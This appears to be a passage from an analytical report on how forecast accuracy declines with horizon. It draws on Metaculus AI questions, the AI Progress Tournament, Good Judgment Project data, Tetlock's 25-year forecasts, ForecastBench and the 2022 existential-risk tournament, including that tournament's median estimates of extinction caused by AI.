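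Metaculus objected that the 0.237 figure came from a subset of its AI questions, and that 0.207 was not "near chance". It also simulated outcomes assuming the community's average probabilities were exactly right, and the score on 64 questions was worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations. So the result is compatible with good calibration, and the questions may have been hard.

That is a fair answer to the claim that the forecasts were no better than coin tosses, but 50% is an easy baseline to beat. The Community Prediction's skill score against it is 0.17. If 36.5% of Metaculus' 64 questions also resolved yes, the skill score against the base rate would be only 0.11. The numeric forecasts have a much higher skill score of 0.44, and Metaculus found less than a one-in-a-thousand chance that luck in the choice of questions could explain their lead over the baseline. However, that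 baseline spread probability evenly over the permitted range, which nobody who had looked at the current value or the recent trend would have done.

None of this shows how accuracy changed with time, because Metaculus again averaged each question's score over the whole time it was open. Grilo also found a correlation of 0.03 between the Brier score and the time from a question's publication to its resolution, across 33 AI questions. With so few questions, the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.4.

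When a reader asked how the scores looked further from resolution, Grilo took these figures from the track record page:

| Time before resolution | All questions | Community Prediction, all | AI questions | Community Prediction, AI | Metaculus Prediction, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 1,710 | 0.092 | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 |
| 1 month | 1,463 | 0.112 | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 |
| 6 months | 777 | 0.127 | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 |
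| 1 year | 334 | 0.145 | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 |
| 3 years | 57 | 0.133 | 1 | 0.292 | 0.007 |

This is the most direct evidence available on Metaculus' AI questions, but the two AI columns conflict. The Community Prediction gets steadily less accurate as time to resolution increases, and at one year it is slightly less accurate than always forecasting 50%. The Metaculus Prediction, made from the same users' forecasts on the same questions, is more accurate at one year than at one month.

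The small number of questions is probably a large part of the reason. With 13 questions, a single miss at 90% confidence adds 0.06 to the average. The three-year row contains only one question, on which one aggregate was off by 8 percentage points and the other by 54. The rows also contain different questions, because a question that was open for two months has no score at six months. Only 13 of the 46 AI questions appear in the one-year row, and Grilo notes that questions that stay open longer tend to have lower base rates. Isolating the effect of time would require following the same 13 questions to resolution.

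The all-subjects columns have larger samples. In these columns, the community's score worsens from 0.092 to 0.145 over the first year, then improves slightly at three years. At five years it is 0.278, but this is based on only eight questions.

### The AI Progress Tournament

In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money for accuracy. Of the 111 questions, 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. The questions were numerical and covered scores on AI benchmarks, measures of computing power, counts of new research papers, and economic indicators such as the share prices of technology companies. Prieto scored the Metaculus Prediction as it stood when each question closed.

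The average log score was 0.701, compared with 0 for an even spread over the permitted range. Since e^0.701 is about 2, a typical forecast gave the true value about twice the density that an even spread would have. About 70% of the forecasts beat the even spread. A Metaculus employee commenting on Prieto's post warned against reading much into that percentage. Even someone who gives the exact probability of each total of two dice beats an even spread only two times in three.

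The average for all numeric questions on Metaculus was much higher, at 2.17. Prieto suggested that the AI questions might be harder, or that they attracted less or lower-quality effort. The Metaculus employee said the comparison might also be unfair because many of the tournament's questions had closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual for the site. If so, some of the gap between 0.70 and 2.17 is due to the longer forecast horizon.

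Prieto found no such effect within the tournament. A regression of log score on the time from a question's close to its resolution gave a slope with a 95% interval from −0.002 to 0.002, and controlling for the kind of question did not change the interval. Prieto concluded that there was no strong evidence that performance was worse at about two years than at less than one.

The interval is wider than it looks because Prieto's spreadsheet lists horizons in days. A slope of −0.002 per day is a fall of 0.73 in a year, slightly more than the entire average score. Forecasts could have gone from twice as good as an even spread to no better than one within a year, and the result would still have been "no detected effect".

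The published limits are rounded, so the true interval is a little wider. Refitting the line to the spreadsheet's figures gives a fall of 0.03 a year, with an interval from a fall of 0.90 to a rise of 0.84. If the true fall were 0.73 a year, a test with this many questions and this much scatter would detect it only about 40% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take roughly 190 questions, and more if their outcomes were linked, as they were here.

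The resolved questions fall into two groups, 46 with horizons of up to about a year (eight months on average) and 23 with horizons of 22 to 24 months. For a calibrated forecaster, doubling the width of the distribution lowers the expected log score by ln 2, or 0.69. If the necessary width grows with the square root of time, as it does when good and bad months partly cancel, the expected score should fall by about 0.5 between eight months and 22. The actual averages were 0.69 for the shorter group and 0.73 for the longer, but the difference has a margin of error of about 1.1 either way, which is too large to detect a fall of 0.5.

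A few questions account for most of the poor performance. The two worst scores, −8.07 and −5.67, were for forecasts of how much graphics-card performance a dollar would buy. Prieto blames both on the same economic shock, the price spike that followed the pandemic amid supply chain disruption and cryptocurrency mining. The median forecast for January 2022 was three times the true value. Both questions were in the shorter group. Without them, that group's average rises from 0.69 to 1.03, and the longer group looks worse instead of the shorter one.

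The tournament's design allows a better comparison, because organisers asked about many of the same quantities at several dates. In the spreadsheet, 18 quantities have one forecast that came due in the first half of 2021 and another that came due in late 2022 or early 2023. The later forecast scored worse on ten of them and better on eight. On average the score fell by 0.53, close to what the square-root rule predicts, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of 1.5 to a rise of 0.5. Two language benchmarks account for the whole average fall. In early 2021 forecasters had correctly bet heavily that the records on both would stand for a few more months, and they earned scores of nearly 6, too high for a two-year forecast to match.

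Forecasters made the same kind of bet on COCO, a benchmark for detecting objects in images, and it went badly. Four months before the question resolved in June 2021, the forecast put almost all of its probability on the record staying near 57.4. A paper published a month after the question closed helped push the record to 58.7, and the forecast scored −2.61. On an index of image classification results, early forecasts were close to the eventual value, then drifted away from it as months passed without a new record. Prieto guesses that people overreacted to the lull, becoming too confident that nothing would change. So these forecasts sometimes got worse as the resolution date approached.

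The clearest sign of an effect of time is in the paper counts. The questions covered much the same research fields at each date:

| Counting period ended | Time from close to resolution | Questions | Average error of the median forecast | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 4 months | 6 | 5% | 1.22 |
| January 2022 | 10 months | 6 | 11% | 0.98 |
| February 2023 | 22–24 months | 5 | 18% | 0.76 |

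The error nearly quadrupled and the log score fell at each step, by about 0.3 a year overall. Some of this decline in accuracy comes from the design of the questions. A third of the counting period was already over when the June 2021 questions closed, while the 2023 questions had almost all of theirs left. The 17 questions are also far from independent. All 11 of the later forecasts were too high, apparently because forecasters expected exponential growth in papers to continue and it slowed.

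Prieto found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power and paper counts. These errors cancelled out in the pooled data, which showed no bias. When a forecast was too optimistic, it was usually far too optimistic, and the result was more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. Prieto doubts that some of the non-benchmark questions measured AI progress, since many of the world's top supercomputers mostly run numerical simulations.

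Forecasters did better on an earlier series of Metaculus questions, from late 2019 and early 2020. Top forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.77 on the 11 numeric questions that had resolved. Eleven questions are too few to tell whether the people, the questions or the timing explains the difference.

Open Philanthropy commissioned questions with horizons from six months to more than six years. The longest-running question in Prieto's analysis resolved about two years after closing, so even a much more precise version of this test could not have measured the accuracy of forecasts made three or more years ahead.

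### AI questions that ask for a date

Two years before Prieto, Rethink Priorities scored the Metaculus community's forecasts on 259 AI questions. It used the forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, which avoids scoring forecasts made after the answer had become obvious.

Of the 41 questions that asked when something would happen, seven had resolved. Six of these resolved earlier than the median forecast, and five resolved before the date by which the community gave only a 25% chance of resolution. These seven can overstate how much the speed of AI surprised the community, because questions that resolve late were still open (a problem known as censoring). Rethink Priorities therefore checked how likely each of the 41 had been, according to the forecast, to resolve by mid-2021.

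| Forecast chance of having resolved by then | Questions | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |
| 25–50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1 |
| 75% or more | 5 | 2 |

The forecasts implied that between 6 and 16 questions would have resolved, depending on where the questions lay within each band, and seven did. In the top band, they implied that at least 3.75 of the five would have resolved, but only two did. If anything, forecasters had expected events too soon, which is the opposite of what the seven resolved questions suggest. The evidence is thin, and commenters on one of the open questions in the top band say it perhaps should have resolved already.

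That last problem affects more than one question. The person who wrote many of the unresolved AI questions told Rethink Priorities that up to 40 overdue ones would be settled within weeks, but eighteen months later this hadn't happened. Treating "still open" as "hasn't occurred" in this dataset therefore leads to some errors.

The results on yes-or-no questions were in the same direction. On 41 questions about whether some development would happen by a deadline, the community's probabilities implied that about 17 would happen, and 11 did. If those probabilities were right and the questions were independent, the chance of 11 or fewer would be 2.5%. Rethink Priorities expected AI developments to be correlated, which would make that chance higher, and called its evidence weak. All the yes-or-no questions had horizons under a year, with a median of 77 days.

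Forecasts on numeric questions were overconfident. Only 2 of 16 results fell inside the middle half of the forecast distribution, whereas about 8 would be expected if the forecasts were well calibrated. Of the other 14, progress was faster than forecast in 8 and slower in 6. The 2 results inside the range were both counts of research papers, which Rethink Priorities thought were easier to extrapolate. Prieto's later figures suggest that paper counts don't stay easier to extrapolate much beyond a few months.

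### What Metaculus has scored since 2023

Metaculus doesn't appear to have published scores for AI questions by forecast horizon from 2024 to 2026. Its research in that period mostly compared AI forecasting systems, or bots, with people. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reviews that work and reports that Metaculus' selected professional forecasters still beat individual bots as of May 2026, although the bots were improving.

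These tournaments provide little evidence about long horizons because Metaculus designed them to produce results quickly. According to Metaculus, the spring 2026 round opened in January and scored 173 bots on 297 questions that all resolved by the end of May. No forecast in that round could have had a horizon longer than about five months.

The data for a better test probably exist. Prieto left 42 tournament questions unscored in June 2023, some of which had opened more than six years before they were due to resolve, and Metaculus keeps dated forecasts for its AI questions. Scoring the forecasts at fixed intervals before resolution, and comparing each question only with itself, would avoid the changes in question mix that make the track record page hard to interpret. The sample would still be small and come from a single period of AI progress.

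## Scored forecasts on world politics and other subjects, from weeks to 25 years

Researchers have scored forecasts about wars, elections and borders over much longer periods than forecasts about AI, in one case over 25 years. These studies ran long enough to measure how quickly accuracy fell as the time to resolution grew.

### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament on world politics. The Good Judgment Project won with a team of thousands of volunteers. At the end of each year, it called the most accurate 2% of them "superforecasters" and put them in teams together for the next year.

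Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 of the project's forecasters on 199 questions from the first two years. The questions were open for 109 days on average and for 418 at most. The average Brier score was 0.15, compared with about 0.27 for spreading probability evenly over the possible answers. (The project used a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so its figures are halved here to match the rest of the report.)

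According to *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, the superforecasters, who were the top 2% of a large group, stayed highly accurate two years in a row. Luck can't be the main explanation, because any top 2% will include some lucky people, but their scores should then get worse.

AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes the best-known result about forecast horizons. Across all four years, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. The two figures probably come from different mixes of questions. If questions were open for 109 days on average, at most about a third of them can have been open for 300 days, and the real share was probably much smaller. If those long questions were easier, as long questions on PredictionBook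 seem to have been, then saying that superforecasters can see three times as far ahead overstates their advantage.

Superforecasters had a similar lead in later data. Karvetski (2021), in *Superforecasters*, compared 219 superforecasters with 14,179 users of the public site Good Judgment Open on 108 questions from 2015 to 2021. The questions were open for 214 days on average. For forecasts made on the same question on the same day, the superforecasters' average score was 0.083 and the public's was 0.130. The superforecasters were ahead at every point up to 300 days before resolution. Their forecasts made 30 days before resolution were about as good as the public's on the final day. The public's forecasts made 30 days ahead were worse than the superforecasters' at any range.

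The same-day comparison is fair because both groups had the same question and the same available news. Comparing one group 30 days before resolution with the other at 300 days again mixes different questions. Karvetski wrote the paper for Good Judgment Inc, which sells superforecasters' forecasts. The superforecasters' lead shrinks from 36% to 25% after combining each group's forecasts into one, which suggests that much of the public's disadvantage was random error that averaging removes.

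*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021), a peer-reviewed analysis of the original tournament, examines this kind of error directly. It divides forecasting error into three parts. Bias is a consistent tendency to forecast too high or too low, information is the part of a forecast that tracks the outcome, and noise is variation unrelated to the outcome. The analysis covers only the last 60 days before resolution and only questions open for up to 180 days.

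They illustrate this with two tosses of a fair coin and the question of whether both will land heads. Someone who has seen neither toss should say 25%, for an expected Brier score of 0.19. Someone who has seen the first toss says 50% or 0%, and scores 0.125. Someone who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one also says 50% or 0%, equally often, but scores 0.25. The last two people's forecasts vary by the same amount, but the variation improves the score when it comes from information and worsens it when it is noise.

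Thirty days before resolution, ordinary forecasters overestimated the chance that the status quo would change, while superforecasters had almost no such bias. Reducing noise helped throughout the full 60 days, while bias mattered more early on and information more near the end, according to slides from the business school INSEAD (2023). That makes sense if little can be known about an event far in advance. Early on, better forecasters would then gain mostly by avoiding mistakes, and their greater knowledge would help later.

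Most of the project's forecasts had horizons of one to six months (Muehlhauser 2019, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*). The superforecasters' lead is therefore well established at horizons of a few months, and reasonably well established up to most of a year. They answered longer-range questions, including some about AI, in a separate tournament in 2022.

### Experts looking 25 years ahead

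The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who co-led the Good Judgment Project, had earlier written that nobody had shown they could predict anything about politics or economics ten years ahead beyond the "excruciatingly obvious". By 2022 he had data to test this. In 1988 and 1997, as a side project to a larger study, he had asked specialists in world politics for forecasts 5, 10 and 25 years ahead.

In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts on two sets of questions. The first set, asked in both 1988 and 1997, was about whether each of 21 countries or groups would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons and back the claim with a test. The second, asked only in 1997, was about 40 possible border changes and secessions. The 1988 forecasts came from 13 people, including 4 experts on nuclear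 proliferation. The 1997 forecasts came from 34 people, including 11 experts on proliferation and 9 on borders. The non-experts were also professionals in world politics.

The table compares their Brier scores with the scores from always forecasting the base rate for the same subject and period. The skill scores are calculated from the rounded figures, so they are approximate.

| Subject | Years ahead | Base rate | Always giving the base rate | Non-experts | Experts | Experts' skill score |
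|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | about 0 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The raw scores got worse with time on both subjects, and Tetlock and colleagues estimate that the error grew 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. But part of this would have happened even if the forecasters had lost no skill, because the base rates also rose towards 50%.

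The skill scores allow for this. On nuclear weapons, experts removed about two-thirds of the baseline's error at ten years and still removed half at 25. Their only failure to beat the baseline was at *five* years, when just one of the 42 forecasted changes had happened and there was almost nothing to detect. On borders, skill held up for ten years and had mostly gone by 25. The log score is even less favourable. Experts and non-experts both averaged −0.51 on borders at 25 years, and always giving the base rate would have scored about −0.53. (This depends somewhat on the decision to count forecasts of 0% as 1%, since the log score would otherwise be infinitely bad whenever such an event happened.)

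So the experts still beat the baseline slightly after 25 years on both subjects. This small lead understates their skill, because nobody in 1997 could have known that 23% of these borders would change.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, the same team's reply to commentators, also reports how well forecasters separated events that happened from those that didn't. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened had received a higher probability than an event that didn't happen, so guessing gives 0.5. On proliferation, experts' scores fell from 0.98 at five years to 0.97 at 25, and non-experts' fell from 0.93 to 0.89. On borders, scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75, and expertise made no real difference.

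The explanation in the reply comes from one of the commentators, the political scientist Daniel Treisman. A country needs certain materials, technology and motives to build a nuclear bomb, and a specialist can check for them, whereas borders change for many different local reasons, and few people know about all of them. On average, the experts gave India, Pakistan and North Korea a chance of over 70% of declaring nuclear weapons within 25 years, and non-experts gave them a little over 50%. The experts also gave lower probabilities than the non-experts for most of the countries that stayed non-nuclear. Their worst miss was Iran, which they gave a 52% chance.

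### How much weight the 25-year result can bear

The nuclear result rests on very few events. Across both years and all three horizons, only ten of the 126 outcomes were yes, and they came from three countries. Five of the ten come from Pakistan's 1998 tests, which counted for several forecasts. Pakistan tested in response to India, so the ten outcomes represent fewer than three independent events. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if experts and non-experts were equally accurate, a gap this large would appear less than once in 1,000 tries, but their test treats all 126 outcomes as independent.

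The researchers acknowledge the other weaknesses. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of the answers were 0%. The researchers also chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters "a sporting chance". A sceptic can fairly object that predicting in 1997 that Sweden would not build a nuclear bomb took little insight. The researchers reply that the experts still beat the non-experts when only the difficult countries are counted.

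The forecasts also show how people stretch a probability over a longer period. If the risk is constant and the chance over five years is f, the chance over T such periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

If the yearly risk stays constant, a 20% chance in five years implies 36% in ten and 67% in 25. The forecasters' answers were closer to this rule than to simple addition, but most people who started at 10% or more raised their forecasts for later dates by less than it implies. The rule is only a guide, because real risks can rise or fall over time. Still, a forecaster who anchors on a short-range number can be well calibrated at five years and much too low at 25.

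The researchers fitted a curve to the scores at the three horizons and extended it further ahead. On this curve, the border forecasts reach 0.25, the score for always saying 50%, just after 50 years, while the proliferation experts still score better than that after 100. As in niplav's estimates, 0.25 is too high a threshold, since always giving the base rate scored 0.17 on borders at 25 years. The curve also keeps rising towards 1, the score for being certain and wrong every time, and three points are too few to show whether accuracy would follow it.

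Forecasts of rare disasters are harder to judge. In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Proliferation experts said 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, and non-experts said 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the experts got better scores. If there had been a nuclear war before 2007, the non-experts would have scored better, with 0.73 to the experts' 0.85 (lower is better), so nobody can tell from one run of history which group had the better estimates. For longer periods the groups' averages were almost the same, at about 30% for 50 years and 40% for 100, so the experts' better record doesn't help in choosing between them.

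### Why older predictions settle so little

Many people made predictions in the 1960s and 1970s whose target dates have passed. Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, looked for studies of how such predictions turned out and commissioned a new one. The main conclusion was that it is difficult to learn much from them.

Many long-range predictions were too vague to mark right or wrong. One from 1964 was that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", which might or might not describe a chess computer. Others were precise but hard to check, because the relevant statistics are inconsistent or no longer exist. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which makes their results hard to judge. Getting half right is a good result for someone who was 50% sure of each prediction but a bad one for someone who was 90% sure. There was usually no baseline either, so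 a long list of correct predictions may only mean that they were easy.

Muehlhauser also found that forecasters often had little reason to try hard, since nobody planned to check their answers. When one method did better than another, the studies were seldom designed to show why. Even the results of a good study may not apply to other people's questions. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote their forecasts quickly, often about things with no clear base rate, whereas Tetlock's questions were carefully worded and mostly had a clear base rate.

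Tetlock's earlier research avoided most of these problems, and people often cite it as proof that the accuracy of expert forecasts falls to chance within five years. Muehlhauser checked the figures and found that accuracy fell *towards* chance between the short-term questions (one or two years) and the long-term ones (mostly three to five years), but by less than expected.

Two later reviews of past futurists came to different conclusions. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, drew on the research firm Arb's grading of old predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky thought Asimov's record was impressive and Heinlein's was poor, with Clarke's in between. The same year, the software engineer Dan Luu graded a different group of futurists in *Futurist prediction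 methods and accuracy* and found that most were wrong far more often than right. Luu also thought Arb's grading was too generous.

The disagreement is hard to resolve because most of the predictions came without probabilities. A reviewer can calculate only the share that came true, which depends on how bold the predictions were and how charitably the reviewer reads them. Someone who is right about 30% of surprising claims may know more than someone who is right about 90% of safe ones. We can't plot accuracy against horizon from either review, and I give both much less weight than Tetlock's small but properly scored study.

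### A better test that has only just started

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a continuing comparison of human and AI forecasters that could eventually fill this gap. Some of its questions come from regularly updated data, such as the number of protests in Niger each month. Forecasters answer each of these questions for eight dates, from 7 days to 10 years ahead. Because the subject stays fixed, longer-range questions can't look easier just because they cover different subjects. The base rate can still change with the horizon, so each horizon needs its own baseline.

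In the first round, in 2024, superforecasters clearly beat the best AI model on 200 questions. The leading models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, did about as well as a crowd forecast, the median of the public's answers to each question. Those models are long out of date, but professional forecasters were still ahead of individual bots in Metaculus' short-range tournaments in May 2026.

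ForecastBench's one-year forecasts have started to come due. The first three-year forecasts, the next longest, will come due in 2027, and the first ten-year forecasts in 2034. If AI systems match superforecasters on its data questions before 2027, that will show parity only at horizons of up to a year. Its other questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and until they resolve, ForecastBench scores answers to them against the crowd's latest forecast. A system can therefore do well on them for a while by agreeing with the crowd, even if the crowd is wrong.

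### How similar AI is to these subjects

AI progress, like nuclear proliferation, depends on a few inputs that specialists can track (for AI, these include chips, money and skilled researchers), and a small number of organisations do most of the leading work. If Treisman is right that regular causes make a subject predictable, knowing about those inputs should help forecasters predict AI progress too. Some AI policy questions also resemble the nuclear ones, because the status quo usually holds and a forecaster can start from how rarely similar laws or treaties have passed.

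Questions about AI capabilities lack the features that seem to have helped most. The nuclear forecasters could go through a list of countries, most of which had the same nuclear status 25 years later. There is no comparable list for AI. The systems change every few months and many important questions are about things that have never happened, so a base rate from the past decade may not apply to the next one. Tetlock and colleagues expect accuracy to fall faster when base rates are unstable, but they had no fast-changing subject to test this on.

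Slow change also limits how wrong a forecaster can be. Someone who misjudged the pace of proliferation in 1997 would have been off by a country or two in 2022, but assuming the wrong growth rate for AI can put a forecast off by a factor of 35 after four years. So the 25-year results are probably closer to a best case for forecasts of AI capabilities than to a typical one.

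## The 2022 tournament that asked about AI progress and human extinction

Tetlock's 25-year study covered subjects that change slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute, which he co-founded, later included questions about AI in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and human extinction. The questions had end dates in 2024, 2025, 2030, 2050 or 2100. The institute wanted to know whether people who were accurate about the near future shared a particular view of the distant future.

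Participants worked through four stages, revising their forecasts and writing up their arguments in teams. The institute paid for accuracy and for persuasive explanations. It couldn't check forecasts about distant years such as 2100 in time to pay for accuracy, so for dates after 2030 it rewarded those who best predicted what the other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. Forecasts closed on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

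The experts were not a random sample of their fields. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters, and that 42% of experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Concern about AI causing extinction is common in the effective altruism movement.

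### Too slow on AI, too fast on climate technology

Among the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the clearest misses were on AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
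|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Best score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Best score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The four benchmark questions were about scores by June 2025, a little under three years after the tournament closed.

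A low number in this table can reflect a narrow range rather than a bad forecast. On questions with a numeric answer, the table gives the probability that forecasters assigned to a range containing the result. Suppose a forecaster spreads probability evenly over scores from 50% to 100%, and the result is 88%. The same forecast gives a 10% chance to a score between 85% and 90%, a 20% chance to one between 80% and 90%, and a 40% chance to one of 80% or more. The table can therefore show that superforecasters did worse than experts, because both groups faced the same range on each question, but not that superforecasters did worse on MMLU than on QuALITY. The institute also reports that models scored well above what participants expected, so the low numbers don't just reflect narrow ranges near the middle of the forecasts.

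The Olympiad question was about the year of a gold, which raises a similar problem, because the chance of a gold *in* 2025 is smaller than the chance of one *by* 2025. The superforecasters' probability was low on either reading. If their 2.3% was for 2025 alone, adding 2.3% each for 2023 and 2024 would bring the total to only about 7%. Treated as a yes-or-no forecast, 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95, and the experts' 8.6% has a score of 0.84. The experts' forecast was close to that of Christiano, who gave 8% that February.

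Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 65, so if the four questions were independent, the experts would have given the combined result 65 times the probability that the superforecasters did. But the questions weren't independent, and the faster-than-expected improvement of large language models probably accounts for most of each of the four misses. Superforecasters also underestimated progress by the widest margin in an earlier exercise on benchmark scores, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), but that exercise covered some of the same years and also used MATH.

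Participants also seem to have underestimated spending. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* that the superforecasters' median forecast for spending on the largest AI training run in 2024 was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million. Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. The superforecasters then expected spending to grow by 6–11% a year, while Epoch AI's range was 34–91%. Even at the closest rates in those ranges, 11% and 34%, spending would differ by a factor of three after six years if it started at the same level.

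On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake and overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

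The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters on both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore reflect both knowledge of AI and the optimism that specialists tend to have about their own technology, and four linked questions aren't enough to show how much each contributed. The pattern also counts against a simple correction, such as assuming that technology will always arrive sooner than forecasters say.

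### Accuracy on all 38 questions

Over the whole set, the superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The best and worst of the tournament's groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Since the experts did better on AI, the superforecasters must have done better on other topics. Both groups were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

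Individual participants still failed to beat either the no-change baseline or the continued trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A no-change forecast would have been wrong on all four AI questions in the table, so the baseline's good overall record must come from the other subjects. The result is a reason for caution about forecasting in general, but it doesn't mean that people should forecast AI by assuming it won't change.

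Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between the 50th and 84th percentiles. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change baseline, but no evidence that they beat the trend baseline.

Combining forecasts helps most when people make different mistakes. Suppose each forecast of a benchmark score has an individual error with a standard deviation of 20 points, plus an error of 10 points that everyone shares. One person's mean squared error is 20² + 10² = 500. Averaging 80 people's forecasts cuts the individual part from 400 to 5 but doesn't change the shared part, so the total falls by 79%, to 105. If the shared error is 30 points, averaging cuts the total by only 30%, from 1,300 to 905. Medians behave in much the same way. Most participants were wrong about AI in the same direction, so a larger panel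 of similar people wouldn't have helped much.

### What the groups said about extinction

The original report defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. These are the median probabilities that AI would cause each, from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts, as given by the researcher Rose Hadshar:

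| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction: superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction: AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe: superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe: AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

For extinction from any cause by 2100, the medians were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts across all fields.

Nobody knows how well people can express probabilities this small. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the question used odds, such as "1 in 1,000", rather than percentages. An employee of the institute thought the wording would affect tournament participants less, since most experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities, but the tournament didn't test this. The institute's research director says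 in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

Reciprocal scoring seems to favour the lower estimates. Among the fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers, the median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088%, and among the top fifth of AI experts (five people) it was 0.24%. Hadshar adds that superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting each other, which may mean that they belong to a small community and talk a lot. The method also rewards people for knowing the consensus, so it is least useful where the consensus is wrong, as it was about AI benchmarks.

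### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The institute checked whether the participants who were most accurate at two or three years also agreed about 2100, which would be a reason to give their long-range estimates more weight. It compared each person's score on the resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

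With 169 people, this test could have missed a weak link, because the 95% margin of error on a correlation near zero is about 0.15 either way. The participants' scores are also partly luck, which pulls any observed correlation towards zero. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a noisy forecaster, 6.5% worse than a perfect one, wins a 50-question tournament 24% of the time. According to *The forecasting proficiency test*, it takes on the order of 100 questions to tell good forecasters apart reliably.

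Suppose that "reliably" means that 80% of the variation in people's scores comes from skill. If a is the share that comes from skill on a single question, the share on k questions is

ka ÷ (1 + (k − 1)a).

If skill accounts for 80% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy scores on 100 questions, it accounts for about 60% on 38 questions and 14% on four. The observed correlation equals the true correlation times the square root of this share, which is 0.78 for 38 questions and 0.37 for four. A true correlation of 0.2 between general forecasting skill and beliefs about risk would therefore appear as 0.16 on 38 questions, just large enough to notice. But if skill at forecasting AI is what matters, and only the four AI questions measure it, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.15. Links between the questions would reduce it further. Among the roughly 30 AI experts, the margin of error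 on the correlation is nearly 0.4.

So the test is fairly good evidence against a strong link between general short-range accuracy and views on extinction, but it provides very little evidence on whether people who understand AI progress well tend to be more or less worried.

More questions of the same kind might not have shown who was right about 2100 either. The original report found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least concerned about AI, so the two groups would probably have received similar scores.

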